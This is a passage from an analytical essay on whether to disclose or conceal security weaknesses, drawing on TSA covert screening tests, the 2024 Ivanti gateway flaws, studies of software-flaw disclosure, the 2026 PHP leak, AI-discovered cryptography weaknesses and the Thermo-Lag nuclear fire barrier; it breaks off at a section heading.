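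The 2015 tests looked mainly at body scanners. The scanner's software draws a box around anything unusual on a generic outline of a body, and a screener then has to find out what it is. In *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration’s Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, Roth (2015), then the inspector general, told senators that his staff had tested whole checkpoints under real conditions at eight airports of different sizes. They found "layers of security simply missing". Machines, procedures and people all failed, and the results were consistent across the airports.

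Roth could not give senators a failure rate in public because TSA classifies the results of these tests as Secret, along with trends, comparisons and specific weaknesses. TSA can restrict other details as Sensitive Security Information (SSI), a label for unclassified material that could harm transport security if released. The inspector general sends the full report to the department and to Congress, and gives the public a short summary. Roth thought the Secret classification was justified, but he fought TSA over its use of the SSI label.

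### The leak of June 2015

On 1 June 2015, Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported for ABC News in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that TSA had failed 67 of 70 tests, or almost 96%. In one test, a tester set off an alarm, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake explosive he was wearing. The journalists relied on unnamed officials who had been briefed on the results, and wrongly wrote of "dozens" of airports where Roth later counted eight.

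That evening the Homeland Security secretary, Jeh Johnson, moved TSA's acting head, Melvin Carraway, to another office in the department. WLRN (2015) reported that Johnson would not confirm the figure because the results were secret, but said the department took them "very seriously". He ordered TSA to revise its screening procedures at once, train every officer, give supervisors intensive training, and retest the equipment in use across the country. He also objected that "the numbers in these reports never look good out of context", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Changes at TSA following Homeland Security airport probe*.

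### How misleading was the number?

Johnson had a point, because a 96% failure rate at the checkpoint does not mean that 96% of attacks would succeed. A real attacker also has to get a working bomb, avoid the intelligence agencies, and set the bomb off among people who may fight back. Richard Reid got explosives aboard a plane in his shoes in 2001, and passengers and crew stopped him. Even a modest chance of arrest may also deter some attackers, whereas an auditor risks little if caught.

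The screeners performed poorly, even allowing for the small number of tests. They stopped three of 70 testers, and if the tests were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share they would stop is roughly 1% to 12%. At the top of that range, about seven out of eight testers would still get through.

Roth told senators that the 2015 testers were auditors "without any special knowledge or training". Their results are therefore fairly good evidence about ordinary attackers, at least for the kinds of item they carried. They may still have had some advantage over a stranger, because their office had been auditing TSA for years. In 2013 John Pistole, then head of TSA, had defended the agency against earlier test results by calling its red teams "super terrorists" who knew exactly what its protocols were. Success by testers like that would show only what insiders can do, much as AISI's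 jailbreaks show what experts can do.

According to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, Roth later told a House subcommittee that the results had not surprised TSA, because its internal tests had produced similar ones. His office had also found serious weaknesses in an earlier generation of body scanners in 2011, in access to secure areas in 2012, and in the screening of checked baggage in 2014. TSA had not improved its baggage screening since 2009, despite spending more than $550 million.

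To judge Johnson's objection, people would have needed to know what the testers carried and how the results compared with earlier rounds. TSA kept this information secret, perhaps for good reasons, so the public could not check whether the context supported him.

### Summaries without numbers

On 22 September 2015, almost four months after the leak, the DHS Office of Inspector General published the official summary, *Covert Testing of the Transpiration Security Administration’s Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015; the misprint is in the original). The office explained what it had set out to test, but said that the number of tests, the names of the airports and the results were restricted. It made one recommendation, which it did not describe.

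The summary did not indicate whether the screeners had done well or badly. In testimony a week later, Roth called the results "disappointing and troubling", but those words would fit a failure rate of 30% as well as one of 96%.

After another round of tests, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of TSA’s Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) was a little more direct. It said the office had "identified vulnerabilities" in the screeners' performance, their equipment and the procedures, and made eight recommendations, but it again gave no test figures. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, quoted an unnamed source who put the failure rate above half and, when ABC News asked whether it was 80%, replied, "You are in the ballpark."

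If both unofficial figures are right, the share of testers that screeners stopped rose almost fivefold, from about 4% to about 20%, but about four in five still got through. The comparison is shaky because the second figure is vague and the two rounds may not have been equally difficult.

Anyone who relied on the official summaries would probably have concluded that screening had got worse. In 2015 the inspector general's office mentioned no failures and made one recommendation, while in 2017 it reported three kinds of weakness and made eight recommendations. According to HSToday, a security news site, the office's summary of later tests on checked baggage listed the same three kinds of weakness and kept all three recommendations secret. By then the wording had become a formula, and readers could not use it to judge how well screening had worked in a given year.

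Members of Congress who had seen the secret results in 2017 publicly expressed alarm, but the failure rate was not released. Representative Mike Rogers told TSA's new head, David Pekoske, that his agency was "broken badly". Pekoske accepted the findings and promised better training, procedures and technology.

An official could have said that screeners caught fewer than half of the testers, or that screeners had improved since the last round, without telling an attacker which item to carry or which airport to choose. Even a rough figure might still embolden someone who had assumed that the checkpoints worked, which is the best argument for withholding it.

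### Thirteen permitted readers

In July 2025 Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem let passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints, ending a rule that dated from Reid's attempted bombing. On 26 August the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, sent her a rare "Seven-Day Letter", which flags an urgent problem. His covert tests had found that TSA's scanners could not screen shoes effectively, according to WTOP's *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its shoes on policy* (2026).

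DHS then restricted the finding so tightly that it obstructed efforts to fix the problem. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that DHS classified a key finding as Top Secret and allowed 13 people to read it, none of them TSA leaders. Cuffari wrote that he had been "unable to substantively engage TSA on this project" since 18 September. By late March 2026, almost five months after the final report, TSA had still not sent its required response. Noem had told lawmakers under oath that DHS had carried out every recommendation, but Cuffari wrote that his office had received no evidence of this.

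TSA may have known at least some of what the final report said. In a letter her office published in *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*, Senator Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat, reminded TSA's acting head of her testimony that she had read the report in November 2025 and agreed with it. If so, secrecy alone doesn't explain why TSA failed to reply.

Secrecy gave the department time to fix the weakness, but the press reported it while auditors still considered their recommendations unresolved. This disclosure was also more useful to an attacker than the one in 2015, which gave only a failure rate and so showed that screening was weak but not where.

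IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* notes that DHS disputed the criticism. Duckworth wanted passengers to take their shoes off again until the inspector general had tested a repair, but the department has kept the shoes-on policy. Price (2026), in *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’*, reports that Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, told a House hearing on 18 November 2026 that the policy had never put travellers at risk. Mullin may know of other protections that make up for the scanners. But if the scanners miss threats in shoes and nothing else catches them, his statement is false assurance, even if no attacker has yet taken advantage.

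### Secrecy markings and embarrassment

Roth and TSA also quarrelled over material much less sensitive than checkpoint results. In January 2015 he published an audit of computer security at New York's John F. Kennedy airport with passages blacked out because TSA had labelled them sensitive security information (SSI). In the DHS Office of Inspector General's *IG Protests TSA's Edits of Audit Report* (2015), he said he feared officials had used the label "to conceal negative information". Most of the weaknesses the audit found were poor conditions in computer rooms and missing fire protection systems, according to Nextgov's *TSA and Inspectors Tussle Over Redactions in JFK Tech Audit* (2015).

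Two years later, in *Transparency at TSA*, Roth (2017) gave a House committee more examples. He said TSA had tried to delete a sentence from a draft report on expedited screening, which explained that passengers in the program did not have to remove "shoes, belts, laptops, liquids, or gels". TSA gave up only after his staff pointed out that its own website contained the same information. TSA had also hidden descriptions of computer problems at Kennedy airport, although his office had already published similar descriptions for Dallas and Atlanta. When he challenged the Kennedy deletions, the office that had made them decided to keep them, and a TSA official would have had the final say even on a formal appeal.

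These examples are strong evidence of inconsistency but weaker evidence of a motive, because a careless official and one who wants to avoid embarrassment may well delete the same sentence. However, a staff report by the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform (2014), backed by members of both parties, concluded that TSA had improperly labelled some information to avoid releasing it. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2018) reviewed TSA's labelling and found errors. It also found that TSA did not consistently track challenges to its deletions, so the total number of challenges was unknown.

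Private companies have used the label in the same way. A U.S. Senate report describes how the chemical company Bayer used it partly to avoid a public debate about the large quantities of methyl isocyanate it stored above ground at one of its plants. The senators wanted the law to state that nobody may use the label to prevent embarrassment.

TSA replied that everything it had deleted from the Kennedy audit was too sensitive to release. In a similar dispute in 2016, it conceded that it did not need to hide weaknesses more than three years old, and withdrew some of its deletions. At the 2017 hearing, TSA's acting administrator welcomed the committee's interest in both transparency and protecting sensitive information (Gowadia, 2017). TSA could also have argued that publishing a weakness at Dallas is no reason to publish one at Kennedy, which may not have been fixed yet, but that would not explain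 why it tried to delete information that was on its own website.

### What followed the leak

The first reforms came before the leak. Roth testified that Johnson had demanded a plan within 24 hours of receiving the preliminary results, and DHS told ABC News that several changes were in place before the story ran. Johnson reassigned Carraway the day the story ran, possibly because of the leak, but Carraway was only the acting head and Johnson already knew how badly the tests had gone.

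Publicity may have kept pressure on TSA afterwards. Roth (2016) called TSA's response to the 2015 tests "significant", unlike its response to earlier ones. In 2017 he argued that TSA had admitted the need for change only because of public oversight and new leaders who took the criticism seriously. Roth's job was oversight, so he had an interest in believing this. The slow response to the shoe finding, which very few people were allowed to read, fits his argument. But Noem also had a political reason to resist a finding against her own popular policy, so the delay can't be attributed to secrecy alone.

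People kept flying after the leak. TSA screened about 1.8 million passengers a day in 2015 and, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026), over 906 million in all of 2025, or about 2.5 million a day. This growth is very weak evidence about trust, because the period included a pandemic and ten years of changing fares and incomes, and a traveller who distrusts the scanners can't choose a different checkpoint. Only polls taken shortly before and after the leak could show whether it damaged confidence in screening, and even then analysts would have to separate its effect from that of other news.

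There is no sign that an attacker used the leaked figure. When Duckworth called the shoe policy dangerous, she cited Reid's attack from 2001, although a recent one would have strengthened her case. But such attacks are too rare for their absence to prove much. Roth's 2015 testimony mentions two people who got explosives onto passenger planes in the 14 years after September 2001, Reid and the Christmas Day bomber of 2009. At that rate of one every seven years, the chance of no such case in the two years after the leak would be about 75%. If the leak had doubled that rate, the chance would still be about 56%. This evidence therefore can't show whether the leak made flying safer or more dangerous. The effect of revealing a weakness should be easier to detect with software flaws, because attackers exploit them far more often.

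## Software flaws: whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders

Unlike attacks on aircraft, attacks on software are common enough for researchers to count them before and after a flaw becomes public.

People who find a software flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker first and the public later, normally once a fix exists. This gives the maker time to repair the product before most attackers hear about the flaw, but customers meanwhile keep using a product that the finder and the maker know is unsafe. The trade-off is reasonable as long as attackers haven't found the flaw themselves, but in a January 2024 case they already had.

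### Ivanti: an order to disconnect

The software company Ivanti sells gateways that control who can connect to an organisation's network, for example when staff log in from home. On 10 January 2024 the security firm Volexity reported that attackers were combining two flaws to run commands on these gateways without logging in. Volexity had first seen the attacks in early December, according to *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure and Policy Secure* (2024) by CISA, the US government's cyber security agency. CISA found that intruders had stolen passwords stored on the gateways and moved into victims' networks.

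The attackers already knew about the flaws, so waiting for a fix before warning customers would not have kept the flaws secret from them. Ivanti released patches on 31 January, three weeks after Volexity's report. In the meantime it offered a workaround, which attackers learned to bypass.

CISA, like TSA, is part of the Department of Homeland Security. It can order civilian federal agencies to act, whereas the department's inspector general can only make recommendations. On 19 January, CISA (2024) told these agencies to apply the workaround, report signs of intrusion and remove any compromised gateway. Twelve days later, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* gave them until 11:59 p.m. on 2 February to disconnect every affected Ivanti gateway, compromised or not.

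Under the same order, an agency bringing a gateway back into service had to reset it to its factory state, rebuild it with updated software, and replace every password, key and certificate the gateway might have exposed. Agencies also had to assume that intruders had taken over the user accounts connected to it. When Ivanti disclosed another flaw on 8 February, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V2* gave agencies that had reconnected their gateways until 12 February to install the new patch.

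Companies, hospitals and state governments could read these orders, but CISA had no power to make them comply.

### The checker that missed intruders

Many customers wanted to know whether somebody had already broken in. TechTarget reported that Ivanti repeatedly urged them to run its Integrity Checker Tool, which looks for new or altered files on a gateway. Attackers had manipulated the version built into the gateway, so in January Ivanti released one that ran from outside it.

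On 29 February CISA and seven partner organisations, including the FBI and Britain's NCSC, warned that attackers could evade both versions of the checker. In real incidents, CISA had found web shells, which are hidden scripts that let an intruder control a device remotely, on gateways where the checker had reported no mismatched files. Some intruders had overwritten files and changed timestamps to hide their activity. CISA warned that the scans could create "a false sense of security". In laboratory tests, it had also found that an intruder might keep full control of a gateway even after a factory reset.

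That last finding cast doubt on CISA's own procedure for reconnecting a gateway, which included a factory reset. When CISA updated the order on 4 March, it warned that an intruder may survive a reset but kept the reset among the steps. It didn't explain how much protection agencies that had followed the earlier instructions should expect.

The warning was otherwise practical. A box on the first page listed three actions to take that day: restrict the gateway's outgoing internet connections, keep its software up to date, and allow only accounts without special privileges to connect through it. Restricting outgoing connections makes it harder for an intruder to download tools or send commands, even if nobody has detected the intruder. The advice was therefore useful to customers who could no longer trust the checker. AISI gave chatbot users no comparable advice about jailbreaks.

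CISA also told customers to search for intruders, to assume that passwords stored on the gateway were compromised, and to consider whether to keep using the product at all. It recommended running the checker too, although it had found failures in the built-in tool and the previous external one. Ivanti had released a new external version on 27 February, as CyberScoop noted. The advice also makes sense because a suspicious file is a good reason to investigate, even if the checker misses too many intrusions for a clean scan to justify ending the search.

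### Ivanti's reply

Ivanti objected most strongly to the laboratory finding. It wrote that neither CISA nor anyone else had seen the technique used in a real attack, and that an attacker who tried it remotely would lose the connection to the gateway. It also said it knew of no intruder who had kept access after both the patches and a successful reset. CISA had claimed only that an intruder "may be able" to persist, so Ivanti was disputing how much its customers should worry about that possibility.

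Ivanti's answer to the checker's failures in real incidents was weaker. It called the checker effective against known methods of attack, and acknowledged that a scan can't necessarily detect an intruder who has returned the gateway to a clean state. Some intruders had done this. Yet Ivanti also told customers that they needed no further resets if they had followed its earlier instructions and had a clean scan. The advice wasn't based on the scan alone, but a customer could easily have been reassured mainly by the clean result.

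Ivanti's complaint about the press was stronger. It said that journalists had reported the order to disconnect without the steps for reconnecting, and that CISA had to revise its wording to make clear that agencies could switch patched gateways back on. Anyone who issues a dramatic instruction should expect some readers to miss the steps for reversing it.

### Counting attacks before and after disclosure

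The Ivanti flaws were public because attackers had already used them. Bilge and Dumitras (2012) studied how often that happens in *Before We Knew It*, using records from 11 million Windows computers running Symantec's security software. They looked up when malicious files that exploited known flaws had first appeared on a computer. If a file appeared before the flaw was publicly announced, attackers had been using the flaw in secret.

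Using data from 2008 to 2011, researchers found 18 software flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws were publicly disclosed, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to secret attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and in one case 30 months. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and detections by antivirus software afterwards, so the upper figure doesn't show that disclosure multiplied the damage by 100,000. An attack that antivirus software detects may well fail, while the victims of a secret attack have neither a patch nor a warning. Secret attacks also tend to be aimed at chosen targets. Before disclosure, attackers had used 15 of the 18 flaws against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers each, but a single break-in at a well-chosen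 company can do more harm than thousands of blocked attempts elsewhere.

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used a comparison group of flaws that stayed secret, which Bilge and Dumitras did not have. Arora and colleagues recorded attacks on 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. They then followed 328 randomly chosen flaws and compared changes in attacks on published flaws with changes in attacks on secret ones.

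They estimated by this method that publishing a flaw without a patch led to 0.74 more attacks per computer per day. The calculation seems to contain a sign error. Between two periods in January 2003, attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28, but the researchers entered the change as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign reduces the estimate to about 0.25. Their regression, which compares each flaw with itself over time, gives about 0.11. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so these smaller estimates are uncertain too. Both still suggest that attacks increase after publication, as most people would expect.

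Patches also help attackers, who can study what the maker changed to find the flaw. In the same data, the first attack came an average of 40 days after publication if there was no patch, and 16 days after if there was one. The risk falls on customers who don't install the patch promptly. Coordinated disclosure therefore can't prevent all the harm of publication, even when everyone follows it.

Anyone who discloses a flaw must also decide how much detail to publish. A study summarised for a course at Temple University found that full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the vulnerable systems, but left the total number of attacks unchanged. Attackers used the flaw more intensively and for a shorter time. This might be acceptable for a defender who can patch within days, but a hospital that needs a month to test an update would be worse off.

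Disclosure also puts pressure on the maker. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) studied whether disclosure speeds up repairs. In 2005 the same four researchers had concluded that it does, and that makers patched a flaw faster if CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of flaws, had disclosed it. Makers may respond faster to a body their customers trust, but CERT/CC may also have handled more serious flaws.

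### Swire's model

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) tries to explain why programmers say there is "no security through obscurity" while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Peter Swire, a law professor, compares a hidden defense to a pit covered with leaves. The pit works well against the first trespasser, but a trespasser who survives can tell everyone else where it is. The owner can dig new pits, but a company that sells a million copies of the same program has put the same hidden defense in every copy. Attackers can also buy a copy and search it for the defense at home.

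Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asks how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, and distinguishes four cases based on the answers.

| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| **Much help to defenders** | Open source: disclose | Information sharing: weigh the two effects |
| **Little help to defenders** | Public domain: disclosure changes little | Military: keep secret |

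An army gains little from publishing a weakness, because it can send new orders to its own soldiers without informing the enemy. Disclosure is more useful when many outsiders run the product, nobody can order them to fix it, and nobody can warn the honest ones without also warning attackers. Both situations applied to CISA, which could have sent orders to federal agencies privately but had no private way to reach every company with an Ivanti gateway.

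The model also helps explain why secrecy is easier to justify for airport scanners than for software. A terrorist who fails at a checkpoint may not get a second try, while a hacker can make thousands of attempts from home. But Swire warned in 2001 that government agencies, which face no competitors, have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for society. Roth's complaints about TSA are consistent with that warning.

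Both effects in the model are hard to measure, and they depend on what someone discloses. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected that Swire's paper seemed to assume disclosure of every detail, which supporters of openness don't recommend. CISA published how to detect the Ivanti intruders and limit what they could do, which helps defenders far more than instructions for breaking in would.

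### When silence does less harm

Suppose a researcher discovers a flaw in a popular gateway, and compare what happens over the next 360 days. All the numbers here are invented:

- While the flaw is secret, attackers who found it independently break into *k* gateways a day.
- Once it is public but has no patch, there are 20 break-ins a day.
- After the patch comes out, there are 300 more break-ins in total, because some customers are slow to install it.
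- The maker needs 90 days to produce a patch in private, but only 30 days under public pressure.
- If the researcher stays silent, nobody fixes the flaw during the 360 days.

Silence then leads to 360*k* break-ins. Early disclosure leads to 30 × 20 + 300 = 900, and coordinated disclosure to 90*k* + 300.

| Secret break-ins a day (*k*) | Silence | Early disclosure | Coordinated disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
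| 0 | **0** | 900 | 300 |
| 2 | 720 | 900 | **480** |
| 10 | 3,600 | **900** | 1,200 |

The best policy depends on the assumed value of *k*, the number of break-ins already happening in secret. Silence is best if *k* is below about 1.1, coordinated disclosure if it is between 1.1 and 6.7, and early disclosure if it is higher. The Ivanti flaws fall in the highest range, so a warning three weeks before the patch was justified.

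*k* is also the number the researcher is least likely to know. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), a report on research by the RAND Corporation, says the disclosure debate had been hard to settle because little was known about how long flaws stay hidden or how many of them other people eventually find. The 312 days that Bilge and Dumitras measured are a reason not to assume that *k* is zero just because nobody has noticed an attack.

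The 90 days aren't fixed either. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* analyses how long a public body should give a maker to patch a flaw before it is disclosed. Too much time allows the maker to delay, and too little may lead to a bad patch. This supports coordinated disclosure with a deadline, since promising to keep a flaw secret indefinitely removes much of the pressure to finish the patch.

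### The PHP leak of October 2026

AI can change *k* quickly, because a model that helps an honest researcher find a flaw can also help an attacker find it. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

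Word of the PHP2Shell flaw leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes widespread fear that attackers using AI would move faster than the fixes. Such a leak is an unhelpful warning because it alarms people before anyone is ready to tell them what to do. But it did let some organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, accept the inconvenience of temporarily limiting access to their sites rather than run a risk they would not otherwise have known about.

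By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation. The first successful attacks came five days or less after disclosure, much faster than the 16-day average from the honeypots of 2003. PHP is a single, very prominent case, so it can't establish a new average, but a customer who plans on having two weeks to install a critical patch is taking a serious risk. Attacks on the Ivanti flaws began a month before disclosure.

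The leak therefore did less visible damage than people feared, at least in its first days. The precautions may have helped, or attackers may have found the flaws harder to use than expected. Some attacks might also not have been detected yet, since the secret attacks in Bilge and Dumitras's data often went unnoticed for months.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

The PHP developers could release a fix within days of the leak, but replacing a weak encryption method can take years because it may be built into phones, websites, and the systems of banks and governments.

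In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to restrict any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

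The companies also say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They may be right, and they are better placed to know than almost anybody else. But outsiders can't check the claim without the findings, and "immediate" doesn't specify how soon the weaknesses could become a threat. Someone who stores medical records that must stay private for decades would want to know whether the threat is two years away or 20.

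The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. In the worked example, this means she expects *k* to rise. If other researchers or their models are likely to find the same weaknesses soon, a pause leaves defenders less time to replace whatever is weak. The NSA's request would look wiser if rediscovery were very unlikely.

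It matters who holds the secret in the meantime. In coordinated disclosure, the finder normally tells the maker, whose job is to repair the product. The NSA protects American systems but also spies on foreign ones, so it can benefit from a weakness that nobody repairs. Its request may still be sincere and sensible, but it would be easier to trust with an agreed date for telling the people who have to replace the encryption.

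### Where the comparison with AI fails

Coordinated disclosure delays news of a flaw until there is a fix. This works for some AI weaknesses, such as the two in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI quickly repaired, but it does little for people who have already downloaded an open-weight model.

The bigger difference is that some AI weaknesses have no complete fix, as the NCSC suspects of prompt injection. A company can still block a particular attack, and it makes sense to keep the details private until then, as in coordinated disclosure. But anyone who waited for a complete fix before admitting that such attacks exist might never admit it.

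Even so, not every announcement helps. In the example with *k* = 10, if a patch never comes, silence leads to 3,600 break-ins over the 360 days, while disclosure leads to 360 × 20 = 7,200. Disclosure does less harm only if customers take precautions that bring the rate below ten a day. A warning about a weakness that nobody can fix is therefore of little use without advice on how to limit the damage, such as the NCSC's advice to restrict what a model can do.

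If attackers already know about the weakness, as they have with prompt injection since 2022, they learn almost nothing new from an official statement, so the rate stays near ten break-ins a day. If the statement persuades customers to take precautions that prevent a fifth of the break-ins, the total falls from 3,600 to 2,880.

Saying that a weakness exists is much less dangerous than publishing instructions for exploiting it. The studies of software flaws mostly measured what happened after somebody named a specific flaw in a specific product, often with technical details or a patch to examine. Their figures don't apply to a general statement like AISI's sentence about universal jailbreaks, which probably helps attackers far less.

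However, learning that a flaw exists may now bring an attacker closer to knowing how to exploit it. An attacker who hears that a particular program contains a serious flaw can ask an AI model to search for it, as many people feared during the PHP leak. A public body can respond by taking more care about naming the exact component while a repair is still possible. It has much less reason to hide that a whole class of safeguards is unreliable, because customers need to know that before they decide what to connect to a model.

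## Nuclear fire barriers and the Boeing 737 MAX: use continues while a safeguard is repaired

CISA could order federal agencies to disconnect a gateway because they could manage without it for a few days. Shutting down a nuclear reactor or grounding a fleet of airliners costs far more, so when a safeguard fails, the regulator may let the reactor or airliners keep operating during the repair. The regulator then usually requires an interim measure, which is a substitute protection such as a human patrol or an extra instruction to pilots.

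An interim measure deserves confidence if somebody has shown that it works, the people relying on it know why they need it, and it has a deadline. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let nuclear plants keep running, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the 737 MAX keep flying, by relying on interim measures that each failed at least two of these tests.

### What the fire barrier was for

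In 1975 a worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to electrical cables at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The fire burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, according to *Nuclear Safety* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Operators need some of those cables to shut a reactor down and keep it cool. Plants therefore have duplicate shutdown systems, and since 1980 the NRC's rules have required at least one of them to stay free from fire damage. Where both systems run through the same area, the operator can place them at least 20 feet apart, with smoke detectors and sprinklers. Otherwise it has to put a fire barrier between them or around one. The barrier must withstand fire for three hours, or one hour if the area has detectors and sprinklers.

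Thermo-Lag, made by Thermal Science, Inc. (TSI) of St. Louis, was a barrier of this kind. Workers fitted panels of it around the trays and pipes that carry cables. In a fire, the material swells and forms a layer of char that insulates the cables. By 1992, more than 80 American reactors used it.

### From "indeterminate" to failed

In October 1989 the owner of the River Bend plant in Louisiana had a laboratory test a three-hour Thermo-Lag fire barrier around a cable tray. The circuits failed within about an hour, and the tray collapsed within an hour and a half. The NRC told other plants about these results 22 months later, in *Information Notice No. 91-47* (1991).

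A team of NRC reviewers then studied about 40 reports of earlier tests and concluded in April 1992 that the barrier's fire ratings were "indeterminate". At a public meeting on 30 July, Ivan Selin, the NRC's chairman, asked Frank Miraglia, who had led the review, "would you care to say that in English?" In the transcript, NRC's *Briefing on Status of Staff Efforts to Resolve Thermo-Lag Fire Barrier Issues* (1992), Miraglia explains that his team could not tell whether the tests had followed the required standards. Selin said the tests "just don't make the point" that the manufacturer had submitted them to make.

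The reviewers had found only that proof was lacking, so the material might still have been good. But by the time of the meeting there was direct evidence against it. TU Electric, which owned the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, had built copies of its own one-hour barriers and tested them in a furnace. In a test on 19 June, the panel under a 30-inch-wide tray began to sag after 17 minutes. After 41 minutes a joint came apart completely and the cables failed.

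The NRC also paid for tests of small panels at NIST. A one-hour panel burned through in 46 minutes. At one point its outer surface was hotter than the furnace because the panel was burning. Another one-hour panel, which the testers deliberately fitted the opposite way round from the maker's recommendation, did not burn through during the hour, but it let through too much heat. The NRC did not consider these small tests definitive, but they showed that the joints were not the only problem.

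### Sixty-five days of partial warning

On 24 June, five days after the joint failed, the NRC (1992) sent the owners of all operating reactors a bulletin that named the product and described the tests minute by minute. The NRC asked owners to find every place where Thermo-Lag protected either narrow cable pipes or trays more than 14 inches wide, and to introduce interim measures there, such as fire watches (people who look out for fires). Owners had 30 days to report back, but the NRC set no date for repairing the barriers.

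The bulletin did not cover medium-sized barriers. A 12-inch tray had apparently passed its test in June, but by the July meeting Miraglia was calling that result indeterminate too. Selin said he hoped Miraglia didn't mean that the staff assumed a barrier was fine whenever the results were indeterminate. Miraglia answered that the barrier had protected its cables for an hour, even if it had not met every requirement.

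Selin was right to worry. On 21 August, Murley (1992), the NRC's head of reactor regulation, wrote in *Planned Actions to Address the Issues from the Office of Inspector General's Report* that the uses outside the bulletin had low safety significance. That week, TU Electric was finishing a second round of tests. A 24-inch tray and a 30-inch tray overheated, their joints opened and their cables were damaged. Heat also damaged cables in pipes of several sizes, including some that were not narrow. These tests were more realistic than those in June, when the testers had insulated the metal supports more thoroughly than the plant did.

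A week after Murley's memo, the NRC (1992) issued a supplement that extended the warning to barriers of every size, and to walls, ceilings and equipment enclosures made of Thermo-Lag. It also required owners to treat a barrier as out of order until a test relevant to their own plant showed that it worked. For the previous 65 days, the NRC had asked for interim measures only where a similar barrier had already failed.

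### Why the NRC let the reactors run

The NRC's main argument was "defence in depth", meaning that a plant does not depend on any single protection. Staff try to prevent fires, detectors and sprinklers deal with those that start, and the barrier matters only if these fail. Murley added that the areas in question contained little that could burn, that a real fire would heat up more slowly than a test furnace, and that even a poor barrier gives some protection.

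These are good reasons for not shutting down more than 80 reactors immediately. Haste was also risky. Commissioner Kenneth Rogers warned at the July meeting that earlier improvements in fire protection had sometimes made equipment harder to inspect and maintain, and may have made plants less safe overall.

But the argument gets weaker with time. A plant that has lost one of its protections has less defense in depth than its designers intended, and Selin said the NRC could not let this continue indefinitely. He called the interim measures "deadly serious" and "not a satisfactory long-term solution".

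In December the NRC (1992) replied to a member of the public whose congressman had forwarded her concerns. It told her that Thermo-Lag sometimes gave less protection than the rules required, and that plants were taking interim measures that were "adequate for the near-term", though it did not say how long that would be. It concluded that there was no immediate threat to public health and safety, and enclosed the bulletin and its supplement. The letter is a reasonable model for a short official answer because the NRC admitted the failure, explained the substitute and limited its reassurance to the near term.

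### How much protection does a fire watch give?

A fire watch can be a person who stays in one place or a patrol that passes at intervals, often hourly. If the barrier may fail in less than an hour, a fire could get through it between hourly patrols.

If a patrol passes every 60 minutes and a fire starts at a random moment, the chance that it burns for more than 41 minutes before the patrol arrives is 19/60, or about 32%. In the June test, 41 minutes was long enough to open the joint. Parts of that tray exceeded the NRC's temperature limit after only 25 minutes, and the chance that a fire burns for longer than that before the patrol arrives is about 58%. Most real fires would heat the barrier more slowly than the test did, and a smoke detector might well raise the alarm first, but if the detector saves the cables, the patrol has added little protection.

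At the July meeting, Miraglia relied on past experience with fire watches, which many plants had used for long periods in the 1980s while they installed the barriers that were now failing. Nobody cited a test of how quickly patrols find fires. The NRC had taken enforcement action against plants whose watches were not diligent, and Selin asked whether fatigue would set in as the work dragged on. Some areas were too radioactive for a person to stand guard, so their owners used closed-circuit television.

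The fire watches had therefore not been shown to work, though they were plausible and certainly better than nothing. The NRC did much better at explaining why they were needed. Plant owners received the test results within days, and Selin questioned his staff at a meeting open to the public.

### How the barrier had been accepted

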